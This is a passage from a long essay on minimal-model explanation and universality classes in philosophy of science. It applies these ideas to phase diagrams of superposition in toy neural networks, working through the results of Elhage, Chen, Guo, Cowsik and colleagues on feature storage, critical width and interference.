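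Batterman originally argued that the explanation stops being causal because it discards so much causal detail. Sullivan replies that the ideal gas law also ignores individual molecules, yet can be part of a causal explanation of why a glass broke. Alexander Reutlinger argues instead that the Hamiltonians before and after the averaging describe the same fluid and neither comes earlier in time, so the step between them cannot be from cause to effect. Sullivan accepts this, but says it is true of every abstraction. The step from a detailed map to a simpler one is not from cause to effect either, and the simpler map can still show where the roads are. In her view, each new Hamiltonian still describes the interactions in the magnet, but in less detail.

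Other arguments locate the explanation in the whole space of possible systems and the paths through it, neither of which is located in time. Sullivan compares this to the way climate scientists consult several models at once while still looking for causes. The comparison is weak, because climate models are alternative descriptions of one climate, while explaining universality means comparing a fluid with a magnet and with systems that do not exist.

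Her balloon example is closer. When a plane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forwards, and a hydrogen balloon would too, because air pressure is higher at the back of the cabin and pushes anything lighter than air towards the front. This single explanation is causal even though it ignores the differences between the gases. But the same cause acts on both balloons, whereas a fluid and a magnet near their critical points have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry, which are less obviously causes.

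Rice makes a related objection to causal accounts in general. He accepts that causes may sometimes explain why a detail is irrelevant, but doubts that one causal explanation could cover every member of a class whose causes are so different. He adds that most causal models describe processes of a particular size, whereas fluctuations of every size matter near a critical point.

Sullivan wants to return the burden of proof to those who say that these explanations are not causal, and her replies to Batterman and Reutlinger achieve this. She does not claim to have shown that the explanations are causal. If they turned out to be, Batterman and Rice would have to give up their claim that their explanation is non-causal, but the mathematics that shows why details are irrelevant would be unaffected.

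### A model of market crashes

Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena*, argue that a model can be minimal in Batterman and Rice's sense and also give a causal explanation. Their example is Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette's (2000) model of stock-market crashes. Each trader in the model occupies a site in a network, is in a "buy" or a "sell" state, and tends to imitate its neighbours, much as neighbouring spins line up in the Ising model. A crash occurs when a large group of traders suddenly enters the "sell" state.

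The model's central quantity is the hazard rate h, the rate at which a crash is to be expected at time t if none has happened yet. It grows as t approaches a critical time t_c:

h(t) ≈ B |t_c − t|^(−α)

Traders want compensation for holding a stock that might crash, so the price rises faster when the hazard is higher. Johansen and colleagues assumed this power law by analogy with the susceptibility of a magnet, which measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a small external field. They did not derive it from the behaviour of traders.

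Prices also oscillate faster and faster before a crash. The formula reproduces this if α has an imaginary part, which makes the oscillations regular in the logarithm of the time remaining. For example, if each interval between peaks is half as long as the one before, the peaks might fall 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before the critical time. In network models, such oscillations typically arise only if the network looks the same when magnified by certain fixed factors, a property called discrete scale invariance. This property suggests a hierarchy in which some traders influence many more people than others do. Jhun and colleagues regard this inference from price patterns to network structure as the core of the model's explanation.

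Jhun and colleagues conclude that crashes are not in the Ising class and do not form a universality class of their own in the physicists' sense. The exponents of the 1987 and 1997 crashes differ by less than 5%, but the exponent of the 1929 crash was substantially different. Graf von Bothmer and Meister fitted the formula to 88 years of Dow Jones data and found no value around which the exponents cluster.

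Jhun and colleagues argue that crashes belong to a universality class in a looser sense. Crashes share these accelerating oscillations, and the renormalization group helps to explain why many different networks would produce them. It carries the networks to fixed points with complex exponents, though not all to the same one. Jhun and colleagues think this is enough for a universality class in the general sense that Batterman and Rice need for Fisher's sex-ratio argument, and so enough to make the crash model a minimal model.

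Jhun and colleagues base their claim that the model is also causal on James Woodward's theory that one thing causes another if changing the first would, at least in principle, change the second. Changing the network so that it loses its scale invariance would move the market away from a crash, and they think regulators could do this in practice. They do not say that the explanation of *universality* is causal. The same mathematics can help explain both why many networks behave alike and why a market crashed, but these are separate questions. This agrees with McKenna's reply to Lange. But Jhun and colleagues add that the causal explanation would fail if real traders did not imitate one another in a roughly hierarchical way, so the model has to be accurate in that respect to explain a crash causally.

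The case for membership in a universality class is weaker for market crashes than for fluids. A fluid and a magnet have the same exponents, whereas two crashes need only follow the same type of curve, with exponents fitted separately to each. A curve with several adjustable constants can fit many price histories. Jhun and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the data support the model and ask what it would then explain, without assessing the quality of the fits.

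### Circularity and the sex ratio

The more loosely a universality class is defined, the greater the risk of circular argument. Rice quotes a definition by Kadanoff that puts two systems in the same class whenever they show an unexpected identity of behaviour. If membership means only that, then saying that two systems behave alike because they are in the same class just repeats that they behave alike.

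Physicists can avoid the circularity. A fluid belongs to the Ising class because of its dimension, symmetry and interaction range, which a theorist could establish without measuring any critical exponents. As Jhun and colleagues remark, someone could in principle first show that two systems share a class and then predict how they behave near their critical points.

The circularity objection applies more strongly to Fisher's model, because biologists have no fixed point to calculate. If they put a species in Fisher's class because its males and females are equally common, membership of the class cannot explain why they are equally common. Biologists can avoid this by defining the class by conditions they can check without counting males and females. For example, sons and daughters must take the same resources to raise, and brothers must not compete with one another for mates. The species that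 Hamilton studied then fall outside the class for a reason other than their sex ratio.

This remedy brings Batterman and Rice close to the view they oppose. The species and Fisher's model now share a set of conditions, and those conditions together with Fisher's reasoning explain the ratio. Lange or Povich could accept this explanation. Batterman and Rice's account remains distinctive only in the additional work of showing that mating systems, genes and body plans make no difference. We need that work to know how far Fisher's argument extends, but it supplements a common-features explanation rather than replacing it.

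### Inferring a class from matching exponents

In his later papers, Rice often infers that a system belongs to a class from measured agreement. One of his cases is a study of bacterial colonies by Bonachela and colleagues (2011). Different strains gave similar exponents for the roughness of a colony's edge, which suggested that the strains' microscopic differences did not matter. The researchers compared these exponents with those of the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang class, which includes the Eden model, but one exponent did not reliably match. They then replaced the noise in their model, which varied from moment to moment, with "quenched" noise, which stays fixed, and found a different class that fitted all the exponents they had observed.

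Their willingness to move the colonies to another class shows that the match was a real test, which the first candidate failed. But the number of matching exponents can overstate the evidence. In the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang class, roughness grows with time to the power 1/3 and with system size to the power 1/2, and the time a system needs to reach its final roughness grows with its size to the power 3/2. The third exponent is the second divided by the first, so agreement on all three amounts to at most two independent checks.

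Sandpile models show that an apparent match between two systems can later prove wrong. In the version by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), grains drop one at a time onto a lattice, and a site with too many grains topples onto its neighbours, which may topple in turn. The sizes of the resulting avalanches follow a power law. Manna (1991) introduced a version in which grains move to randomly chosen neighbours, and he expected it to belong to the same class. Ben-Hur and Biham (1995) compared additional exponents and found that the two models belong to different classes. Both models are simple enough to simulate in full, yet physicists misjudged their relation for several years.

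Rice accepts such matches as a reason to use a model, but sets a higher standard for explaining a widespread pattern. Scientists must show how the pattern depends on the features that characterize the class, and that the remaining differences between its members are irrelevant. They can do this with the renormalization group or another technique. This standard remains close to the 2014 one.

### What each side would demand

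These philosophers' arguments imply fairly definite requirements for claiming that a caricature explains a real system.

| Position | What the modeller must show | What the modeller can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lange | The model shares the features responsible for the behaviour, and there is a reason why the explanation runs from model to target | Why those features are so widespread |
| Povich | The model shares the relevant features, which need not be causes | The answers to the three questions |
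| McKenna, defending Batterman and Rice | The model and the target belong to one class, and the details that distinguish them are irrelevant | Whether the model resembles the target in other respects |
| Rice, to use a model | The model and the target belong to one class, for instance because their exponents match | Why the class exists |
| Rice, to explain a pattern | The pattern depends on certain features, and the other differences are irrelevant | Any mechanism common to all members |
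| Sullivan, for a causal explanation | The simplified description still represents causal information about the real system | Microscopic detail |
| Jhun and colleagues, for a causal explanation | Changing some feature in the model would change the outcome, and the real system has that feature | A single set of exponents |

The demands conflict most when a caricature and a real system have the same exponent and nobody knows why. Rice would let scientists draw conclusions about the real system from the caricature. McKenna would let them use it to predict and calculate, but would not yet call it explanatory. Lange and Povich would ask whether the caricature contains the features that produce the exponent in the real system, which the matching exponent alone doesn't show. All four would have reason to measure a second exponent, because the sandpile models seemed to share a universality class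 until someone measured a second exponent for them.

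## The phase diagram of sparsity and importance

The behavior at the boundaries of the toy model's phase diagram determines whether the model has critical exponents to compare with a language model's. The simplest version of the diagram is for a model with two features and one hidden dimension, and a few lines of algebra give its main boundary.

### Two features in one dimension

As in the basic set-up, the two features, A and B, are each active with probability p, independently of each other, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. A has importance 1 and B has importance r, which is at most 1. The hidden space is a line, so each feature's direction is a single number, its weight. Toy Models of Superposition compares three ways of using the line: store A alone (weights 1 and 0), store B alone (0 and 1), or store both in opposite directions (1 and −1). The paper leaves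 the algebra to a notebook. The formulas below are a separate hand calculation from the toy model's equations, with the biases of the opposed pair fixed at zero.

Storing A alone reproduces A perfectly. For B the network can only output a constant, and the best constant is B's average value, p/2. The remaining error is the variance of B. The average of B² is p/3, because a uniform value between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, and subtracting (p/2)² gives

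L(A alone) = r (p/3 − p²/4)

Storing B alone costs the same without the factor r, so it is never better while r is at most 1.

With the opposed pair, the line holds the difference between the two values. A's readout is this difference if it is positive, and B's readout is the same difference with its sign reversed. If only one feature is active, both readouts are exact. If A is 0.7 and B is 0.2, the line holds 0.5, so the network returns 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and it is wrong by 0.2 on each. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

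L(pair) = (1 + r) p²/6

The pair has the lower loss when

p < 2r/(1 + 2.5r)

This threshold is about 0.57 when the features are equally important, 0.44 when B is half as important as A, 0.16 at a tenth and 0.02 at a hundredth. The loss from dropping B is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from interference is proportional to p², so however unimportant B is, storing it lowers the loss once the features are sparse enough. If r exceeds 1, A and B exchange roles. The region where the pair has the lowest loss therefore peaks at r = 1, where all three regions meet.

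The best arrangement changes abruptly at this boundary. At r = 0.1, as the features become sparser, B's weight stays at 0 until p falls to 0.16, then jumps to −1. The loss is 0.0047 on both sides of the boundary, but its slope with respect to p is 0.025 above it and 0.059 below it. The change is therefore first-order, as Elhage and colleagues confirmed analytically in their own version of the calculation.

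### The trained diagrams

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks across the same plane, varying B's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the features' probability of being active from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting map has the same three regions as the theoretical one, in which B is absent, shares the line with A, or has the line to itself.

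The agreement is not exact, because a trained network can use any weights and biases. At r = 0.1 and p = 0.16, the two formulas both give a loss of 0.0047, but an opposed pair in which B has a weight of −0.7 and a bias of 0.04 has a loss of 0.0044. At r = 1 and p = 0.57, biases of 0.13 lower the pair's loss from 0.109 to 0.096. The real boundary therefore lies at a somewhat higher p than the formula gives, and the jump there is smaller than from 0 to −1.

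Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind, examined this in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He solved the two-feature model exactly, without biases, and found that in part of the diagram the best weights shift continuously from one arrangement towards another as sparsity changes. This explains a blurred patch in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet. He also found a region missing from the original diagram, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are both about 0.71, with the *same* sign, and the network outputs half the sum of the two features for each one. The change between the confused and opposed arrangements does appear to be a jump. "First-order" is therefore accurate for some of the boundaries in the smallest diagram but not all of them.

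For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues gave two features importance 1 and varied the importance r of the extra one. They compared four arrangements, two that drop a feature and two that put a pair of features in opposite directions and give the remaining feature its own dimension. The formulas above still apply, because a feature at right angles to the others has no interference. If r is below 1, the extra feature joins a pair at the same threshold as B did. If r is above 1, pairing the other two gives a lower loss, since their interference adds p²/3 instead of (1 + r)p²/6, and the extra feature gets its own dimension. As its importance grows, the extra feature is first absent, then stored with overlap, then stored alone. The trained networks again gave a similar map. The theoretical map does not include the arrangement in which all three features overlap.

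A phase diagram can easily show false superposition at high sparsity if training stops too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports results for networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features looked superposed when each was absent 95% of the time, and 82% when each was absent 99% of the time. After 8,000 steps the effect had vanished. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

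The phase diagram also changes with the network's design. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and reported in another comment on the paper that they look quite different with other activation functions (the functions, such as ReLU, that a network applies to weighted sums of its inputs). *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) plotted phase diagrams for toy versions of networks split into sub-networks, called experts, and found that the experts allocate their dimensions differently from an undivided model. These results support the existence of regions with and without superposition, but not any particular shape for those regions.

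### Regular shapes and plateaus

With more features, the region of superposition divides into many smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at a range of sparsities. They measured the dimensions per stored feature as 30 divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since a stored feature has a length near 1 and a dropped one a length near 0. As the features became sparser, this ratio fell unevenly, staying at 1 for a while and then at 1/2 over a wide range, where the features formed opposed pairs that each shared one dimension.

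They also defined a dimensionality for each feature separately:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposed pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each arrow's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, so its dimensionality is 1/2.5 = 2/5. The trained features clustered at such fractions:

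| Dimensionality | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) |
| 2/3 | Triangle (three in two) |
| 1/2 | Opposed pair (two in one) |
| 2/5 | Pentagon (five in two) |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (eight in three) |
| 0 | Feature not stored |

Most of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons spread out on a sphere. Optimizing the toy model is a similar problem when only one feature is active at a time. Each stored feature brings a fixed benefit, so the remaining task is to arrange the feature directions to minimize interference. Opposite directions add no loss, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

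In a 30-dimensional network, features form many small shapes at right angles to one another. Features in different shapes do not interfere, which limits how many can interfere with one another at once. A triangular bipyramid, for example, has five features in three dimensions. Three form a triangle in one plane and have a dimensionality of 2/3 each, while the other two form an opposed pair perpendicular to that plane and have 1/2 each. This is why Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if all five shared the space equally.

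Making features unequal distorts the shapes and eventually breaks them. The five-feature pentagon collapses once one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Correlations between features also change the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made six features occur in three pairs that were always active together, very sparse features formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became denser, one pair after another merged into a single direction, and all three had merged once the features were active more than about a quarter of the time. A phase diagram of sparsity and importance is therefore one slice through a larger space that also has axes for the correlations between features.

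### Polygons, training data and lower sparsity

The diagrams so far show the best arrangement for a given kind of data, regardless of the number of examples. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) varied the number of examples. They studied six features in two dimensions in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input contains exactly one active feature. For this case they derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction.

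They then asked which polygon a Bayesian statistician would favour after seeing N examples. Bayesian inference doesn't select a single best network but spreads probability over all possible weights. The probability of the region around a polygon depends on its free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ N L + λ log N + constant

The Bayesian distribution favors the polygon with the lowest free energy, which depends on its loss L and its local learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity that is lower when more of the nearby weight settings do equally well. A pentagon with the sixth feature dropped has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The pentagon is simpler because the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can vary without changing the loss, and each of these three parameters lowers λ by a half. This simplicity gives the pentagon the lower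 free energy when there are few examples, but the hexagon's lower loss outweighs it as the number of examples grows. The predicted change was at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled networks from the Bayesian distribution.

This is also a crossing of two smooth curves, but the number of examples N varies instead of p. Because the whole distribution contributes to the outcome, both polygons have some probability at any finite N, and the kink is slightly rounded.

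When Chen and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, starting near a square and using 1,000 examples, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the polygons' losses and dropped between them, for instance from square to pentagon. They never observed the step from pentagon to hexagon in training, although the hexagon was the better arrangement at that amount of data. They conjecture that every jump in training has a Bayesian transition behind it, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the jumps they saw. The missing hexagon step shows that a Bayesian transition need not produce a jump in training, so researchers cannot tell from the best arrangement which one a trained network will have.

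Neubauer and Assis, in an informal follow-up, moved away from the extreme limit. They kept six features and two dimensions, made sure that each input had at least one active feature, and varied how often the others were active. At each of ten sparsities they trained 400 networks, half starting from the best hexagon and half from a noisy square. The lowest losses belonged to the following arrangements, where a corner is an arrow tip on the outer edge of the drawing:

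| Probability that each other feature is active | Lowest-loss arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0.036 or less | Hexagon |
| 0.062 | Pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.108 | Pentagon and four-cornered shapes, about equally good |
| 0.189 | Several four-cornered shapes |
| 0.329 | Triangles and four-cornered shapes |
| 0.574 | Five-cornered shapes with positive biases |

As the features become denser, the number of corners falls and then rises again where the biases have changed sign. Networks that started from the square often missed the best arrangement because one or more features died early, with a tiny weight and a large negative bias that training did not undo. Neubauer and Assis describe their work as incomplete, and their ten sparsities limit how precisely they can locate the boundaries between their rows.

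They also remark that the best hexagon, with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, is not the one that Chen and colleagues analysed. The two differ because the data differ. In the follow-up, an active feature always has the value 1, so its reading is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours' readings are 1 − 1 = 0, and the loss is zero. In the limit that Chen and colleagues studied, an active feature can have any value between 0 and 1. The same hexagon would have a loss of 0.083 there, compared with 0.048 for theirs, because the bias sets the reading of every weak feature to zero. Both kinds of data favour a hexagon when features are sparse, but the lengths and biases depend on how the features' values are distributed.

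### What Elhage and colleagues claimed about real models

Elhage and colleagues called their toy models "useful proxies" for the superposition they suspected in real networks. Their evidence was that the models' predictions fit four observations about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons exist in many networks, and they often share a layer with neurons that respond to only one feature. Both observations match a version of the toy model that has neurons in its hidden layer. Polysemantic neurons also become more common in later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer, and they are especially common in an early part of language models, where a neuron might have to distinguish the English word "die" from the German one. These two observations match the prediction that rarer features overlap more.

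This is weak evidence for superposition in particular. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons also become polysemantic if a network stores its features at right angles, without overlap, but rotates them relative to the neurons. The increase in later layers is better evidence because the toy model predicts this trend, but it relies on a guess about how rare the features are.

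Elhage and colleagues did not claim that the phase boundaries in language models lie where the toy model has them, or that the two share a universality class. They listed how realistic the models are as an open problem. They did hope that, if superposition is a phase with a boundary, a region without any superposition may exist for every network. Researchers might then push a network into that region, though this would probably reduce performance. The transition could be continuous, as in a magnet, whose magnetisation falls continuously but is exactly zero above the critical temperature. But real networks would need to have such a boundary, and experiments on toy models cannot establish that they do.

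### Why a first-order boundary has no critical exponents

B's weight has no critical exponent at the boundary, because it jumps to zero instead of shrinking towards it.

The difference between the two losses does vanish at the boundary. For equally important features, it is about 0.33 times the distance from p = 0.57. But the difference between any two smooth curves that cross at an angle also vanishes linearly at the crossing, including the free energies of water and steam. A universality class defined by an exponent of 1 would contain nearly every first-order transition, so we would learn nothing specific about a network from its membership.

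The position of the boundary is informative but not universal, because it depends on the distribution of feature values. Suppose that an active feature always has the value 1, as in the experiments of Neubauer and Assis. Dropping B then gives a loss of r(p − p²). When both features are active, the opposed pair cancels completely and is wrong by 1 on each, which gives a loss of (1 + r)p². The pair now has the lower loss when p < r/(1 + 2r). For equally important features the boundary moves from 0.57 to 0.33, and for r = 0.1 it moves from 0.16 to 0.08. The boundary is like a boiling point, which differs from one liquid to the next. To apply it to a language model, one would first need to know the distribution of that model's feature values.

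Some changes in small models are continuous, such as the one McGrath found. Scherlis and colleagues solved another example exactly. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its input features with fewer neurons than features, and the outcome depends on the kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how heavy their tails are. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p. If the kurtosis is 3 or less (p is at least 0.6), every feature gets either a full dimension or none, and a feature jumps from none to a full dimension as its importance grows. If p is smaller, the feature's share of a dimension grows gradually. With six features, three neurons and p = 0.2, a feature gets nothing until it is 0.36 times as important as each of the others, half a dimension when it is equally important, and a full dimension once it is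 at least 1.82 times as important.

This share could be assigned an exponent of 1 at the point where it leaves zero, but that value follows directly from the formula for the best allocation of three dimensions. The derivation doesn't average over small-scale detail or involve fluctuations across a large system, so it gives no reason to expect the same exponent in a network of another design. The physicists' argument requires many interacting parts and a continuous transition. The small models in these diagrams have too few parts, and the transition is not continuous at most of the boundaries. Large toy models may meet both requirements, as the transition that Guo and colleagues found suggests.

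## What stops mattering when the toy model is large

With five features in two dimensions, the loss depends on whether the feature directions form a pentagon or two crossed pairs. With thousands of features, the individual directions barely affect the loss, apart from how much they overlap on average.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues kept the toy model's equations and gave it 10,000 features, all equally important and equally likely to be active. They describe sparsity by the activation density Ē, the average number of features active in one input. In their main example Ē is 50, so each feature is active in 0.5% of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 2. They trained networks of many widths and measured the length of every feature's direction.

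In narrow networks the lengths fall into two groups, one near 0 and one around 1, although nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another. The network stores some features and drops the rest, which Guo and colleagues call partial representation. In wide networks all the lengths are nearly equal, and every feature is stored. To count the stored features, they use the quantity

r = (Σᵢ |Wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ |Wᵢ|⁴

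If 3,000 directions have the same length and the other 7,000 have length zero, r is 3,000. The order parameter, r/n, reaches 1 at the critical width m*, where the two groups of lengths have merged into one.

Each feature is still either represented or not, much as in the two-feature diagram. But one feature is only 0.01% of the total, so the fraction of features represented can rise smoothly while individual features switch from one state to the other.

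Superposition is present on both sides of this transition, since the number of stored features exceeded the width in every network that Guo and colleagues trained in this series. They also showed that when features are independent and this rare, the best network always has superposition, because storing one more feature opposite an existing one lowers the loss, as in the two-feature diagram. So when features are rare, this model lacks the superposition-free region that Elhage and colleagues hoped for.

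### Interference as random noise

When the network reads out a feature, it also picks up interference from about 50 other active features, each contributing its strength times its overlap with the feature in question. Guo and colleagues replace this sum by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its variance is the product of three factors:

- the number of active features among the stored ones;
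- the mean square of an active feature's strength, which is 4/3 for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2;
- the average squared overlap between two stored directions, which they set to (r − m)/(m(r − 1)).

The third factor is the Welch bound, the smallest average squared overlap that pairs of directions can have when r directions of length 1 lie in m dimensions. The derivation starts from an r by r table of all the overlaps. Each diagonal entry is a direction's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal entries add up to r, and so do the table's eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at r²/m, when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the r ones on the diagonal and dividing by the r(r − 1) other entries gives the formula.

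The pentagon reaches this limit. For five directions in two dimensions, the formula gives 3/8, and each direction's squared overlaps with the other four average 1.5/4 = 3/8. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives 0.0009. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m = 0.001, so the best arrangement is only about 10% better than a random one. This is the main reason the arrangement stops mattering in a large network with far more features than dimensions.

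Guo and colleagues tested this with two restricted versions of the network. The first requires all directions to have the same length but lets them point anywhere. Once the width is large enough for full representation, this version's loss, bias and length are very close to those of the unrestricted network. The second fixes the directions at random, and training adjusts only a common length and a common bias. Its loss still follows the same trend with width. Neither version shows the transition, because neither can drop features.

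The interference in trained networks is not exactly Gaussian. As the width grows, it becomes lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian of the same variance. Only positive interference that exceeds the bias gets through the ReLU, so the Gaussian approximation slightly overestimates the loss under full representation. The lopsidedness depends roughly on m/n and disappears as that ratio goes to zero, so the shape of the distribution matters less as the features increasingly outnumber the dimensions.

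### The critical width

The critical width follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it.

Dropping a feature adds its variance, 4p/3 − p², to the loss. This is four times the amount in the two-feature diagram, because strengths now run up to 2 instead of 1. At p = 0.005 it is about 0.0066, whatever the model's width.

Storing a feature adds more error when the network is narrow, because interference is larger. The feature is inactive in 199 of every 200 inputs, so the bias must cut off nearly all the interference. If the cut-off is β standard deviations of the noise, the amount that leaks through falls roughly as e^(−β²/2), and the best compromise is near β = √(2 log(n/Ē)), with natural logarithms. In the example this is about 3.3 standard deviations.

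The same cut-off is subtracted from the reading whenever the feature is active. A longer direction corrects this on average, but weak values then come out too low and strong ones too high. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared error remains. When m is much smaller than n, the variance of the noise is about (4/3)Ē/m, so the cost of storing a feature is approximately

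(Ē/n) × ¼ × 2 log(n/Ē) × (4/3)Ē/m = (2/3) (Ē²/nm) log(n/Ē)

With n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, this is 0.88/m, which equals the loss from dropping a feature when the width m is about 132.

The network does not store everything at that width, however, because each additional feature also adds interference to all the others. If it stores a fraction f of the features, each of those suffers only f times as much interference, and the average loss per feature is

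f² × 0.88/m + (1 − f) × 0.0067

This is lowest at f = m/265. The network stores half of its features at a width of 132 and all of them at 265. In general, for strengths with mean v̄ and variance σ², Guo and colleagues obtain

m* = [4σ²/(v̄² + σ²)] Ē log(n/Ē)

The factor in brackets equals 1 for the chosen strengths. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises m*, the width a network needs, from 265 to about 460, whereas multiplying the total number of features by ten raises it only to about 380. The required width therefore depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and only weakly on how many exist.

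The formula holds only when log(n/Ē) is much larger than 1, and here it is 5.3. Guo and colleagues' plots of fully representing networks with these settings begin at a width of 350, so 265 is the right scale but probably not the exact value. They have better evidence for the dependence on Ē, because the transitions lined up when they trained networks with different activation densities and divided each width by Ē log(n/Ē).

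### The loss on each side, and the missing exponents

When the width m is far below the critical width, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. This loss is proportional to Ē and changes little with m. When m is far above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, grows roughly as Ē², and falls as 1/m. The loss of language models can also be measured and falls with width, so the 1/m law is a candidate for comparison.

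The simplified formula also implies that the transition is second order in Ehrenfest's classification, like a magnet's and unlike the jump in the two-feature diagram. Substituting the best f into the loss gives 0.0067 × (1 − m/2m*) below the critical width and 0.0067 × m*/2m above it. At m*, the two expressions have the same value and slope but different curvature. The unrepresented fraction, 1 − m/m*, falls linearly to zero, so its critical exponent is 1.

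As in the small model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, this exponent follows directly from the formula for the best allocation, so it is weak evidence for a universality class. The straight line also implies that r/m is constant below the transition. But in the trained networks r/m changes with the width and peaks near the transition, and Guo and colleagues say their experiments cannot reach the regime where it would be constant.

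Guo and colleagues did not measure critical exponents, but they trained ten networks with different random seeds at each of several widths to look for the large fluctuations that mark a magnet's critical point. The spread in r/n increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative spread in the loss showed no peak. Their widths were too coarsely spaced to locate the critical point precisely, so they could have missed a sharper effect. The transition is continuous, like a magnet's, but nobody has yet shown that it has the correlated fluctuations that the renormalization group argument depends on.

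### Weights built by hand

A more direct way to show that a detail doesn't matter is to change it and see whether anything else changes. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) does this with a version of the toy model in which the compressing and reading tables can differ. The paper multiplies the two tables to get one large table, which describes how each input feature affects each output.

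In trained networks with many equally frequent features, this table is simple. In one network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries were 1.29 with a spread of 0.01, the biases were about −0.18 with the same spread, and the remaining entries looked like noise around zero. As the number of features grew, the diagonal entries, the biases and the total interference each became more uniform, and the interference came closer to a Gaussian. The loss then depends on only three numbers: the common diagonal value, the common bias, and the standard deviation of the interference. Training can set the first two freely. The Welch argument sets a minimum for the third, and the trained networks come close to it.

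Cowsik and colleagues then built a table without training. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another, and combined a random selection of its rows, such as 40 out of 256. The resulting table reaches the minimum interference exactly. Plotted in colour, it has a self-repeating pattern that reminded them of a Persian rug, while the trained table looks like static. After they tuned the diagonal value and the bias, the constructed table's loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks across the range of widths.

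Two weight tables that differ in nearly every entry give the same result, which is good evidence that the individual weights are irrelevant to the loss. This evidence covers only the loss in one family of networks, and it does not show that changing the architecture or the task would matter as little.

The exact form of the readout also matters little. When features are rare and m/n is much larger than p, Cowsik and colleagues find that the loss per feature scales as p²n/m, apart from logarithmic factors. They show that no other function applied to each reading separately can improve on this scaling, and neither can a rule that keeps some readings and discards the others. Interference has already blurred the strength of each active feature, and no operation on that feature's reading alone can restore it. In the small models, by contrast, replacing the ReLU changed the phase diagrams considerably.

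Cowsik and colleagues' account assumes that networks treat identical features identically, which is not always true. Guo and colleagues' narrow networks store some identical features and drop others. Cowsik and colleagues did see large differences between features in their smaller networks when features were rare and compression was strong, and they attributed them to the small size. They report that these differences shrink as the number of features grows, whereas Guo and colleagues find them persisting at 10,000 features. The two studies may have sampled different regions, since they trained somewhat different networks and the critical width at a given p is a small fraction of n. Someone would have to run both versions at the same narrow widths to settle the question.

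### Details that still matter

Several properties of the data, including the distribution of feature strengths, change the critical width m* even in large networks. The formula for m* predicts that it rises as the strengths become more varied, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments it falls. Solving their approximation numerically, without the simplifications that lead to the formula, correctly predicts the fall. The formula does capture how m* depends on the number of features.

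Guo and colleagues varied how much the number of active features changes from one input to the next, while keeping its mean fixed. Larger spreads raised the critical width and, under full representation, increased the loss. Extreme correlation must eventually have the opposite effect, because a single dimension could reconstruct everything if all features were always active together with fixed strengths.

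Unequal feature frequencies also matter. Guo and colleagues numbered the features from most to least frequent and made the i-th active with probability proportional to i^(−ε). With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most frequent feature is about five times as common as the average one. Raising ε increased the critical width and lowered the loss. Features are stored in order of frequency, with the rarest last, which delays full representation.

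The simplest Gaussian approximation fails to predict the lower loss because it treats all stored features alike. Guo and colleagues therefore extended it to let each feature take up a different share of the m dimensions. A frequent feature then gets more than the average share of m/n, has less interference, and needs a weaker cut-off. The extended approximation matches the direction of the changes in trained networks but overestimates their size.

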